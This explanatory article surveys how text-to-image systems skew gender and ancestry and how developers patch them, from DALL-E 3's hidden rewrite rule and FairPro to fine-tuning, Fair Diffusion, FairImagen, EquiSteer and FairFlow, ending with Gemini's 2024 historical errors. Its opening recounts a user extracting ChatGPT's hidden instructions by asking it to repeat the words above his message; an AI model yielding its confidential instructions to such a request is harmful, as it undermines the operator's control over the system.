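Users uncovered the instructions behind the rewriting. In a February 2024 essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Conitzer and Leben describe how Leben asked ChatGPT in December 2023 to repeat all the words above his message. The reply included instructions to state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms", to use all possible descents with "EQUAL probability", and to avoid the words "various" and "diverse". Those words were presumably banned because a phrase like "diverse doctors" doesn't specify each person's descent or gender, so the image model falls back on its defaults.

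The rule's examples of descents were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Drawing equally from that list would make a third of the people white, because it includes both "Caucasian" and "White", and none of them East Asian. The list was only meant to give examples, but a language model could easily treat them as the only options. An instruction to use equal probabilities also doesn't guarantee equal shares, since the language model still picks each word according to probabilities it learned in training. The rule also required choices to be "grounded in reality", which can conflict with equal shares in any occupation where the real shares are unequal.

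A month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone. He and Leben report obvious effects on pictures of scientists and basketball players, and say they can't be sure why OpenAI removed the rule. All of this relies on ChatGPT's account of its own instructions, which could contain errors, although the rule closely matches the approach in OpenAI's system card. Some diversity instruction seems to have remained, because Baum and Villasenor still found "a diverse group" in DALL-E 3's expanded prompts that spring, even though the old rule had banned the word "diverse".

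### The arithmetic of a blind rule

An equal-probability rule is blind if it makes the same draw whatever the prompt is about. Its effect depends on the image model's default and on how often the model follows the added word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model draws white people 90% of the time by default. The rule picks one of five ancestries with equal chances, and the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise reverts to its default. The white share becomes

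0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16 + 0.18 = 34%

The first term covers images in which the rule picked "white" and took effect, and the second covers images in which the rule had no effect. More than half of the white people in the final set come from the 20% of cases where the rule failed. If the rule always worked, the white share would be 20%, and if it worked half the time, the share would be 55%.

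The prompt's subject affects this sum only through the default. If the default were 100% white because the people really were all white, the result would be 36%, which is the kind of error Gemini made in its images of German soldiers.

Compliance also depends on whether the added word fits a stereotype. Dai and colleagues tested this on Qwen-Image, an open model, by comparing requests that agreed with a stereotype with requests that contradicted it in the same scene. Overall, the model followed 72% of the requests that agreed with the stereotype and 48% of those that contradicted it. Where all three of its images for the neutral prompt had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97% and 54%, and 31% of the images that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it anyway. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man every time the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

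Putting those strong-default figures into the example, with "white" as the stereotyped trait, gives a white share of 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.31, or about 44%. This estimate is rough, because the figures mix race with gender and other traits and come from deliberately difficult scenes. But it suggests that a single compliance rate is too simple, because a patch is likely to work worst on the prompts with the strongest defaults, which need it most.

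Dai and colleagues also tested rewriting itself. They asked a language model to make each neutral prompt less stereotypical while keeping its subject and scene, and had Qwen-Image draw the result. Their score gives an image credit only if it still depicts the original prompt, and more credit the less it shows the stereotype:

*S* = 100 × the average of *Y*(1 − *b*/5)

*Y* is 1 if the image fits the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the stereotype rating from 0 to 5. Without any patch, *S* was 27.4. General rewriting lowered it slightly to 26.6, because the drop in stereotyping didn't make up for a fall in the share of images that fit the prompt, from 87.5% to 76.4%. When the language model also received the particular stereotype, *S* rose to 36.0.

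For the mover prompt, the language model added "dressed in work attire" without a hint and left gender alone. With the hint, it added "regardless of gender". A real product would have to identify the relevant stereotype without being given it. When Dai and colleagues had software look up the stereotype in their own collection, it retrieved the right one 40% of the time, and *S* reached only 30.3. With a second judging model, used on a subset of the prompts, *S* showed no significant gain even when the right stereotype was supplied. Rules like DALL-E 3's avoid the search by always varying gender and ancestry, even where that makes no sense.

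### When the language model adds to the skew

A language model that reads or rewrites prompts can add its own stereotypes. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studies this in eight image models, including two added in a later revision. Four of them use a language model to process the prompt: SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. The language model often writes no new prompt and serves as the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the image. The system prompt still affects those numbers because the language model processes it together with the user's words.

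Their benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts, with 256 at each of four levels of detail:

- an occupation, such as "an accountant"
- the occupation with one trait added, such as "male accountant"
- the same with an activity, such as "a male accountant is preparing financial reports"
- a long description that a language model wrote from the bare occupation

Each model drew ten images per prompt. A separate model labelled the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type, and Park and colleagues left out any trait that the prompt had specified. For each remaining trait, the bias score is the distance between the observed shares **p** and equal shares **u** over *N* categories, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

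‖**p** − **u**‖ / √(1 − 1/*N*)

With two genders, this is the difference between their shares, so a set of nine men and one woman scores 0.8. Even a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would average about 0.25 on sets of ten, so a score of 0 is not a realistic goal.

Park and colleagues conclude that systems with a language model are more biased, but the gap is fairly small. When a model called InternVL3 labelled the images, the two Stable Diffusion and two FLUX.1 models, which use older kinds of text encoder, had average bias scores between 0.81 and 0.84. SANA and Qwen-Image, which use language models, averaged 0.86 and 0.87. When GPT-4o labelled the images, one of the FLUX.1 models scored 0.886, above SANA's 0.859. The models also differ in their training data and much else, so comparing them can't show how much the language model contributes to the bias.

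Removing the system prompt is a better test, because everything else stays the same. With the prompt, the language model favoured one gender for many occupations when choosing between sentences such as "He is a botanist" and "She is a botanist". Without it, 27% of the male-leaning occupations and 36% of the female-leaning ones became neutral. But the images barely changed. The mean bias score fell from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA and from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image, and SANA's gender score rose slightly. Park and colleagues call system prompts a primary source of the bias, but on this evidence they account for very little of the skew in the images.

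The default instructions look harmless. Qwen-Image's is to describe details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and it doesn't mention people. To see what the language model might be assuming, Park and colleagues had SANA's language model write ten descriptions per prompt under its default instruction, then looked for gendered words. For "a farmer", all ten descriptions used male words and all ten images showed men. When the prompt named only an occupation, the gender leaning of the text matched that of the images 64% of the time. This fell to 55% when the prompt also named a trait, and to 53% when it gave an activity as well.

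The 64% agreement should be compared with what chance would produce. If the text and the images each leaned male for 70% of occupations, independently of each other, they would still agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The written descriptions are also only indirect evidence, because SANA's image generator uses the language model's internal numbers and never receives that text.

Rewriting a prompt without a diversity instruction can worsen the skew by filling in details that the user left open. The language model that wrote CompBias's long descriptions turned "a home health aide" into a woman in her late forties, and gave "a cab driver" a weathered face and the pronoun "his". Qwen-Image's bias score rose from 0.859 with the bare occupations to 0.940 with the long descriptions, while SANA's barely changed, from 0.857 to 0.848.

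### FairPro

Park and colleagues' own fix, FairPro, replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for each request. It uses the language model already inside the image system and needs no training. For "an accountant", it works as follows:

1. FairPro sends the user's prompt to the language model and asks what could go wrong under the original system prompt, such as stereotypes, a lack of diversity or cultural assumptions.
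2. The language model reasons about the request. In this case it notes that people often picture accountants as men, and as middle-aged or older.
3. In the same call, it writes a new system prompt, which asks for a person working in accounting and for representation of various genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds and body types.
4. The new system prompt replaces the default one. The language model encodes it together with "an accountant", and the image generator proceeds as usual.

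These are the bias scores, averaged over all four levels of detail:

| | SANA: default | SANA: FairPro | Qwen-Image: default | Qwen-Image: FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.906 | 0.771 | 0.925 | 0.816 |
| Ethnicity | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.826 | 0.741 |
| Age | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.958 |
| Body type | 0.823 | 0.745 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| Mean | 0.876 | 0.790 | 0.902 | 0.844 |

FairPro lowered every bias score, and the mean scores also fell when GPT-4o labelled the pictures. It had little effect on how well Qwen-Image's pictures matched their prompts, but made SANA's match slightly worse. SANA's gender score of 0.771 still means that, for a typical prompt, about 89% of the people it draws would be of one gender, down from 95%.

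The modest gains may be partly due to FairPro's general instructions. DALL-E 3's rule made the language model pick a particular ancestry and gender for each person. With a general instruction such as "various genders" in the system prompt, the image model still determines who appears in a given picture.

Park and colleagues also tried simpler versions on the bare occupations. Using the same request for fairness in every prompt did slightly worse than the default in both models (0.872 against 0.857 for SANA). Removing the step-by-step reasoning from the full method worsened SANA's score from 0.746 to 0.816. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the language model reason about the specific request, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that rewriting works better when it addresses a known stereotype.

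The scores measure bias as departure from equal shares in every job, including for each age group (young, adult and old) and ethnic category. A set of surgeon images that matched the real workforce would therefore count as biased. Every CompBias prompt starts from an occupation, so the results don't show what FairPro would do with "the US Founding Fathers", where its standing request for inclusive descriptions could do harm.

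### Why developers start with the prompt

Prompt-level patches are popular mainly because they need little computation and are quick to change. Park and colleagues note that retraining a model takes extra data and a lot of computation, and can change its behaviour in unintended ways. FairPro adds about 1.6 seconds to each request, which otherwise takes roughly 35 seconds with Qwen-Image or 7 seconds with SANA. If a patch causes trouble, the developer can delete it, as OpenAI apparently did with the equal-probability rule, and the model itself is unchanged.

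OpenAI's choice for DALL-E 3 shows how much weight a developer may give to speed. It scored several set-ups on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

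OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions and no second rewrite, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. This setup scored 64.0 and achieved about a fifth of the improvement available in OpenAI's own tests. A second language model would have improved the results much more, but users would have had to wait for it on every request.

A patch outside the model also affects only the requests that pass through it. The DALL-E 3 card says that ChatGPT and the API (the direct connection for software developers) had different safeguards in some cases and could produce different results. The line between the model and the patches outside it has been less clear since March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into the language model itself. Its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't mention rewriting prompts for diversity, so outsiders can't tell from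 it whether the current product still uses such a patch.

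## Changing the model after training

Model-level patches try to change the image model's default, which prompt-level patches leave in place. A developer can train the finished model further, add a correction to each denoising step, edit the numbers that the text encoder produces, or shift the model's internal features as it generates the image.

All of these methods need more access to the model than rewriting a prompt does. Someone who can only send text to a commercial product can't use them, so researchers have mostly tested them on openly available models such as Stable Diffusion.

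### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

Fine-tuning is extra training for a finished model. The difficulty in using it against skew is that no single picture is wrong. A male doctor is a perfectly good response to "a doctor", and the problem appears only in the mix. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, get round this by giving each picture in a batch its own target group. Their distributional alignment loss works as follows:

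1. The model generates a batch of *N* images from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
2. Software finds the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group.
3. The software draws *N* group labels at random from the target distribution and matches them to the images in whichever way requires the least total change.
4. Averaging over all possible draws gives each image a most likely target group, *y*, and a confidence in that target, *c*.
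5. If *c* reaches a threshold *C*, the loss penalises the model for a face that the classifier doesn't place in the target group. Images below the threshold don't count.

With *h*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) for the probability that the classifier gives to image *x*ᵢ's target group, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *h*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), summed over the images with *c*ᵢ ≥ *C*

For gender, Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 and a threshold of 0.8. Suppose a batch shows 18 men and 6 women, and the target is equal shares. The smallest change keeps the six women and converts the men whose faces the classifier rates as least clearly male. When the probabilities are calculated, four men get the target "woman", the next four fall below the threshold and get no target, and the other ten stay men. Each update therefore tries to change only a few faces, and it doesn't require an exact 12–12 split, which even a fair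 generator would often miss.

Two further terms limit the damage to the rest of the picture. One compares each image with the one the original model makes from the same starting noise, and the other compares each face with photographs of real people.

Training also requires calculating how a small change in the weights would alter the image produced after about 20 denoising steps. The exact calculation fails because each step's effect multiplies through all the later ones. In a trial using it, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 updates. Shen and colleagues drop the terms that link one step to another, and training then works.

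"Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness" reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and testing it on 50 others. Its bias measure is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. Training for gender and race together reduced the gender figure from 0.67 to 0.16, which is like going from an 84/16 split to 58/42, and the race figure from 0.42 to 0.09. The target doesn't have to be equal shares. Another run aimed for 25% older people in every occupation and got 24.8% on average, though individual occupations varied widely.

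This method needs the most access of the four. The developer must have the model's weights, a classifier for each trait and a lot of computing power (about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips), and must run it again for each new target.

Shen and colleagues also compared the effects of fine-tuning different parts of the model. Training the text encoder reduced the gender bias figure to 0.23, training the image network reduced it to 0.22, and training both reduced it to 0.17. But changing the image network sometimes spoiled skin texture, and it produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. Training had partly changed how the classifier labelled the faces instead of changing who appeared. Shen and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the parts that process language. Even training just five tokens placed before the prompt reduced the figure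 to 0.24.

Commercial developers can fine-tune their own models, but they disclose little about it. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would add more diverse examples to 4o image generation's post-training, the training that follows the main run. This gives the model more varied pictures to imitate, whereas Shen and colleagues' loss measures the mix of pictures the model produces. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI's plan worked, though Balestrio's later audit of GPT Image 1.5 still found a large majority of men.

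### Adding a term to the guidance

A developer can also leave the weights alone and correct each picture as it forms. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, do this by extending guidance, the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence. Ordinary guidance predicts the noise once without the prompt and once with it, then exaggerates the difference. Fair Diffusion adds a third term:

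ε̄ = ε(*z*) + *s* × [ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*)] + γ(*z*, *e*)

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, *p* the prompt and *s* the guidance strength. The new term, γ, pushes the picture towards one description in *e*, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person".

In a product, software would check the prompt against a lookup table of subjects known to produce skewed images. If it found "firefighter", it would choose the direction of the push at random, with a 50% chance of each. The user's prompt stays the same, so no added word can show up as text in the image. To aim for a 70/30 split, the developer only has to change the odds. The method needs no training, but the developer must be able to intervene in the model's computation at every step.

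Friedrich and colleagues chose to correct the output partly because its gender skew often differs from that of the training data. For about 150 occupations, they compared Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures with matching pictures from its training set. The model exaggerated the gender skew for 56% of occupations, reproduced it for 22% and reduced it for 22%, so retraining on rebalanced data wouldn't guarantee balanced pictures.

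The researchers then applied Fair Diffusion to the same model, generating 250 images per occupation. They grouped the occupations by whether they leaned male or female in the training pictures. In both groups, the median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%. Some occupations remained difficult, including "dishwasher", for which the model often drew the appliance. Instructions to depict non-binary people gave unreliable results.

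Fair Diffusion steers each image toward a man or a woman with equal probability, but this doesn't guarantee equal numbers of each. When another team later ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 73.9% of the generated pilots were women, but only 16.2% of the generated nurses were men.

### Editing the prompt's embedding

The text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and some methods try to remove demographic information from it before generation starts. A simplified encoder with only two numbers per prompt shows the idea. Suppose it places "a man" at (5.5, 1) and "a woman" at (2.5, 5). The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the gender direction is *v* = (0.6, −0.8). To remove gender from a prompt *x*, subtract the part of *x* that lies along *v*:

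*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

If "a doctor" is at (7, 4), then *x* · *v* = 7 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = 1. The positive sign means it leans towards "a man", which scores 2.5. Subtracting 1 × *v* moves "a doctor" to (6.4, 4.8). "A nurse" at (5, 5) scores −1, leaning towards "a woman", and the same edit moves it to (5.6, 4.2). Both now score zero for gender but remain distinct. However, "a man" and "a woman" both move to (4, 3), so the edit would also weaken a gender the user asked for.

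Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and gender or race may not lie along a single line. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, therefore look for a whole set of directions to keep. They start with prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and choose a matrix *P* that minimises

−Tr(*P*ᵀΣ*P*) + λ‖*BP*‖²

The columns of *P* are the directions to keep. The first term rewards directions along which the prompts vary a lot, since those carry most of the meaning. The second term penalises directions that separate the groups, whose average embeddings are in *B*. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. FairImagen then replaces every prompt's embedding *x* with *PP*ᵀ*x*.

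Removing gender from the embedding doesn't ensure an equal mix, and it can produce androgynous faces, such as a man who looks feminine. FairImagen therefore adds a random push towards one of the groups, based on how far that group's labelled prompts lie in its direction. Larger pushes improve the balance but make the images worse.

This method leaves the weights unchanged, but the image model has to accept an embedding in place of text. Fu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations, using a fairness score that runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares). The score rose from 0.167 to 0.560 for gender and from 0.193 to 0.389 for race. The gender correction lowered their image quality score from 0.574 to 0.541.

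A prompt-level fix did better in the same test. When Fu and colleagues named a demographic group in each prompt and varied the groups evenly, the scores were 0.732 for gender and 0.444 for race, and the gender version slightly improved image quality. They treat this as an upper bound because a person has to write the prompts by hand, but Nizam and Davis's system writes such prompts automatically. The better argument for FairImagen is that it can leave some prompts alone when they already imply a gender. For "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", it still generated mostly men, while the hand-written prompts introduced some women.

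Embedding edits can reduce bias in one version of a model and increase it in another. Shen and colleagues tested debiasVL, an earlier method that projects out biased directions, on two versions of Stable Diffusion with the same face prompts. Their measure of gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.49 on version 2.1 but rose from 0.67 to 0.98 on version 1.5, where nearly every occupation had become all male or all female.

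One response is to check the picture as it forms and adjust the embedding. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) do this in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*. They first assign each image a group to match a preset target. At intervals during generation, their software estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare the estimate with descriptions such as "a female person" and "a male person", and nudges the embedding towards the assigned group. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26. Early adjustments worked best, because later ones mainly changed details. The test covered six professions and a single prompt template.

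### Steering attention and internal features

The remaining methods act deeper inside the image model and rely on attention, which passes information to each patch of the picture from the prompt and from other patches. In many diffusion models, including older versions of Stable Diffusion, separate cross-attention layers pass information from the text to the patches, and the numbers representing the text don't change. Newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process text and image together, so each can alter the other.

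*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) works on the model's cross-attention layers. It first runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait, such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". From 126 pairs for gender, it calculates a steering vector for each layer at each denoising step, which represents how the layer's output changes with gender.

When a new prompt arrives, EquiSteer checks the first denoising step to see how strongly the output already points along any of these vectors. A strong signal suggests that the user has specified the trait, so the method switches itself off. Otherwise it picks a group *g* at random and changes the output *a* for every patch of the picture:

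*a*′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)*a* + α*s*

The first part removes what the output already contains about the trait, as in the doctor example. *U* holds the directions for all the groups. The second part adds the steering vector *s* for group *g*. The strength α equals the average level the model shows when a prompt names that group.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, requests for a man in a given profession produced one over 99% of the time with the initial check, but apparently only about 73% of the time without it.

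Gaintseva and colleagues compared several methods on that model, using eight professions with strong gender skews and 1,000 images of each. They measured how far the share of each gender was from 50%. The average gap was 0.403 for the unmodified model, 0.264 after Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, 0.167 with Fair Diffusion and 0.051 with EquiSteer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, designed their method for the newer models, which don't have separate cross-attention layers to edit. It has three stages:

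1. **Finding the layers.** They run a pair of prompts, such as a male and a female version of the same occupation, from the same starting noise. They then copy one layer's image features from the second run into the first and measure how much closer the first picture gets to the second. A few layers had by far the largest effect in FLUX.1-dev (2, 18, 26 and 54), and six stood out in Stable Diffusion 3.
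2. **Learning the vectors.** For each of these layers, training finds a vector that makes the features from the first prompt resemble those from the second. A penalty on the vector's size keeps it from also picking up differences in background or lighting.
3. **Steering.** During roughly the first third of generation, FairFlow adds the vector to the image features *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*c*. It then rescales the result to the original length of *h*. The developer sets the target mix through how often each group's vector is used.

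Chen and colleagues also suggest why editing the text alone may not be enough. They tracked Stable Diffusion 3's internal representation of the text as it generated images from prompts that named only an occupation. Early in generation, this representation moved towards that of the stereotyped version of the prompt, apparently because the emerging picture was influencing it. A text embedding that had been made neutral could therefore become biased again once generation starts. FairFlow reversed this drift, although it changes only the image features.

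Both methods need access to the model's internal features while it runs, so in practice only the company that operates a closed product could use them on it. They take little compute to run. FairFlow added 0.056 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 3.2 seconds for FairImagen and 6.0 for Fair Diffusion.

### FairFlow's comparison on two models

Chen and colleagues compared FairFlow with four other methods, using the same fairness score as Fu and colleagues. With *k* groups and shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

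*F* = 1 − Σ|*p*ᵢ − 1/*k*| / [2(1 − 1/*k*)]

For two genders, *F* is twice the share of the less common one, so a 70/30 split scores 0.6. They tested 100 occupations with the prompt "a photo of a face of a [occupation]" and six images for each. Two other programs rated how well the pictures matched their prompts and how good they looked. These are averages over tests for gender, for race and for the two combined:

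| | FLUX.1-dev: fairness | FLUX.1-dev: prompt match | FLUX.1-dev: image quality | SD 3: fairness | SD 3: prompt match | SD 3: image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.128 | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.344 | 0.680 | 0.741 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.342 | 0.666 | 0.730 | 0.327 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| FairImagen | 0.223 | 0.705 | 0.728 | 0.188 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
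| BiasNeuron | 0.248 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.137 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| FairFlow | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.582 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

(SD 3 is Stable Diffusion 3. Weak Guidance adds descriptions of a group to the embedding, and BiasNeuron fine-tunes the parts of the network most closely linked to bias.)

FairFlow had the highest average fairness on both models, 0.548 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.582 on Stable Diffusion 3, with small losses in prompt match and image quality. Fair Diffusion had the best gender score on Stable Diffusion 3, 0.648 against FairFlow's 0.597, but its prompt match fell from 0.707 to 0.583 and its image quality from 0.749 to 0.484. A developer would be unlikely to accept losses that large for a small gain in gender balance.

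FairFlow has a similar trade-off. When Chen and colleagues increased the steering strength on Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score rose slightly to 0.621, but image quality fell from 0.739 to 0.656. For gender and race combined, the stronger setting worsened both balance and image quality. The choice of layers matters less than the method's design might suggest. Steering randomly chosen layers still raised the gender score to 0.430, from 0.113 for the unmodified model.

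Some imbalance is unavoidable with six images per prompt, so chance may explain part of the gap between the average of 0.548 and equal shares. If Chen and colleagues scored each occupation separately and averaged the results, a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would score about 0.69. They don't explain how they combined the scores, but pooling all the images seems unlikely, because FLUX.1-dev's gender score of 0.084 would then mean that 96% of the people across 100 occupations were of one gender.

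The results for the rival methods are less certain. Fu and colleagues reported a gender score of 0.560 for FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3, while Chen and colleagues measured 0.173 with the same formula, face classifier and number of occupations. The unmodified model's scores were fairly close in the two studies (0.167 and 0.113), so the difference probably comes from how each team set up FairImagen. Chen and colleagues also describe Fair Diffusion as adding instructions to the prompt, so their version may not match the guidance term that Friedrich and colleagues used on an older model. FairFlow and EquiSteer share no test here, since Gaintseva and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and SANA.

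### Groups, targets and classifiers

All of these methods need a list of groups. Shen and colleagues started with the seven racial categories of FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, but merged them into four because their classifiers struggled to tell some apart. One of the four combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a model could meet a 25% target for that group without showing anyone Middle Eastern or Latino. Gaintseva and colleagues used five racial categories. Most of the tests treat gender as binary.

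The methods also need a target distribution, and none of them can determine which one is fair. *FairGen* (2025), another method for steering a diffusion model, leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of scope and accepts any target as input. Friedrich and colleagues see this flexibility as giving users control, but they warn that someone could use the same tool to make a bias worse.

Shen and colleagues use a classifier to train the model, and Kim and colleagues use one, CLIP, to steer each picture. Fair Diffusion, FairImagen, FairFlow and EquiSteer can run without a classifier, but their developers still use classifiers to measure the results. The choice of classifier can greatly affect those measurements. Gaintseva and colleagues found that EquiSteer reduced the average gap for body type on SDXL by 31% when CLIP labeled the pictures and by 62% when GPT-4o labeled the same pictures.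 GPT-4o agreed well with human annotators, so the CLIP figure probably understates the improvement.

Most of the tests use short prompts about occupations, such as "a photo of a nurse". These prompts make methods easy to compare, but they don't cover other images users request, such as birthday parties, book covers and street scenes.

### Whether the gains last

Shen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 40 image captions from the web that mention an occupation, such as "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep". Bias fell less than it had on the training template, especially for race. Their racial bias measure had fallen from 0.42 to 0.09 on the template, but it fell only from 0.39 to 0.30 on these captions. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", their gender bias measure fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

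Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the gap between men and women in their own test, but only about one third in a later test by Gaintseva and colleagues. The later test used the prompt "a photo of a [profession]", without the words "the face of". It also used different professions and a different classifier, so the wording may explain only part of the drop.

Training on more kinds of prompts helps reduce bias. When Shen and colleagues added sports, personal descriptions and captions in varied styles to the training prompts, racial bias fell from 0.38 to 0.11 on new sports and from 0.37 to 0.19 on new captions about occupations. However, the model also seemed more likely to draw people who blended male and female features.

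Steering has held up somewhat better under new wording. Gaintseva and colleagues tried EquiSteer on 13 new templates without adjusting it. These are the average distances from a 50/50 gender split:

| Prompts | SANA: before | SANA: after | SDXL: before | SDXL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.473 | 0.097 | 0.381 | 0.075 |
| Paraphrased | 0.457 | 0.100 | 0.376 | 0.100 |
| Long, with context | 0.444 | 0.049 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
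| Several people or subjects | 0.295 | 0.155 | 0.262 | 0.045 |

The new templates appear to have used the same eight professions, so this is mainly a test of wording. EquiSteer did less well on FairImagen's prompts and occupations. Men and women appeared in almost exactly equal numbers across all the SDXL images, with a gap of 0.003, but the average gap for individual occupations was 0.180, roughly a 68/32 split. Some of that may be chance if there were few images per occupation.

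Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow on 50 detailed scenes written by a language model. FairFlow still improved demographic balance on both models while keeping most of the image quality. Fair Diffusion improved balance more in some settings, but again visibly reduced image quality.

Pictures of several people are harder to correct. Shen and colleagues trained only on the largest face in each image, but the effect carried over to the other faces. With three people per picture, the gender bias score for all faces fell from 0.42 to 0.16, and the race bias score fell from 0.44 to 0.19. These scores describe the whole set of images, so they don't show whether individual pictures contained a mix of genders or races.

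EquiSteer picks one group per image and adds the same vector to every patch, which would tend to push everyone in the picture towards the same gender, even if the full set of images is balanced. Its check for specified traits also covers the whole image, so the word "female" in "a female doctor and a nurse" could switch off the correction for the nurse as well. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest handling each person separately, but haven't built that yet.

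None of the experiments above tested whether a patch survives further fine-tuning. This matters for open models, which people often fine-tune on their own pictures to learn a style or a product. The usual training loss has no term for gender or race, so it doesn't penalize the model for losing the corrected mix. Fine-tuning on skewed pictures could therefore bring back the old default. Steering vectors could also fail because they depend on one particular model's internal features, which can shift when the weights change. A developer would probably have to recalculate the vectors and check the results after each update. With an open model, a user can also leave the patch out.

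## When a patch overrides history

Most tests of these patches use prompts such as "a nurse", which leave gender and ancestry open. But a patch that keeps working when prompts are reworded will also act on prompts that determine both, such as "the US Founding Fathers". For these prompts, the more a patch diversifies the people shown, the less accurate the picture becomes.

### Where the line falls

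"A medieval English king" is an easy case because historians know who the kings were, and all were men of European descent. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows Gemini's response to a similar prompt for a historically accurate picture of a medieval British king, and describes the nationalities of the kings it generated as unlikely.

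The prompt "a 1943 German soldier" is nearly as clear. The German army recruited a few thousand Indians, many of them prisoners of war, but millions of men served in it. It would be reasonable for one picture in a thousand to show an Indian soldier, but not one in four.

The prompt "a senator in the 1800s" doesn't specify a country. In the United States, every senator of that century was a man, and all were white except Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, who both represented Mississippi in the decades after the Civil War. An accurate picture of a US senator from that century could therefore show a Black man but not a woman.

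"A Viking in a fantasy game" is the hardest of these prompts because the user may want a tenth-century Scandinavian or a character from an invented world where anyone can be a Viking. Either picture would be sensible, and only the user knows which is right.

A prompt can also determine one trait and leave another open. "A pope" implies a man because the Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope. Race is less certain. The Washington Post (2024) pointed out that observers considered several Black cardinals from African countries contenders in 2024. The prompt "a Renaissance pope" would determine both gender and race.

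For a constrained prompt, the historical record supplies the target distribution, so the developer doesn't have to choose one, such as equal shares or workforce statistics. Demographic factuality is how well the people shown match that record. Some historical groups were mixed, so matching the record can mean showing a mixed group.

### Four pictures at once

The equal-probability rule in the earlier illustration left 34% of the people white. In a grid of four independent pictures, the chance that all four show a white person is

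0.34⁴ ≈ 1.3%

If the model drew every German soldier as white by default, the rule would leave 36% of them white. Only 1.7% of grids would then be all white, and the rest would contain at least one historical error.

The same rule would produce a grid with no white people 17% of the time (0.64⁴). Someone who tried a dozen historical prompts would expect to see about two such grids, and those are the ones most likely to spread on social media. A rule that draws white people in about a third of its pictures could therefore still produce a viral grid with none.

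To keep 95% of four-picture grids free of errors, a system has to get 98.7% of its individual pictures right. A patch that looks fairly reliable when a test scores one picture at a time can therefore still give many users an obvious error.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the start of February 2024, a few days before renaming it Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Google's Imagen 2 model generated the pictures.

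The complaints began with prompts about the present. Adi Robertson of The Verge reports that a former Google employee posted Gemini's responses to requests such as "a picture of a Swedish woman" and "a picture of an American woman", which seemed to show mostly or only people of colour. As Robertson notes in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, the American prompt has no single right answer, because it asks a few made-up portraits to stand for a varied population. Right-wing accounts then tried historical prompts, where the errors were much harder to dispute:

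| Prompt | People Gemini appeared to show | Historical record |
|---|---|---|
| A Founding Father of America | A Native American man, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man | White men |
| A German soldier from 1943 | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman | Almost all white men |
| A US senator from the 1800s | Three women of colour and an Asian American man | All men, two of them Black |
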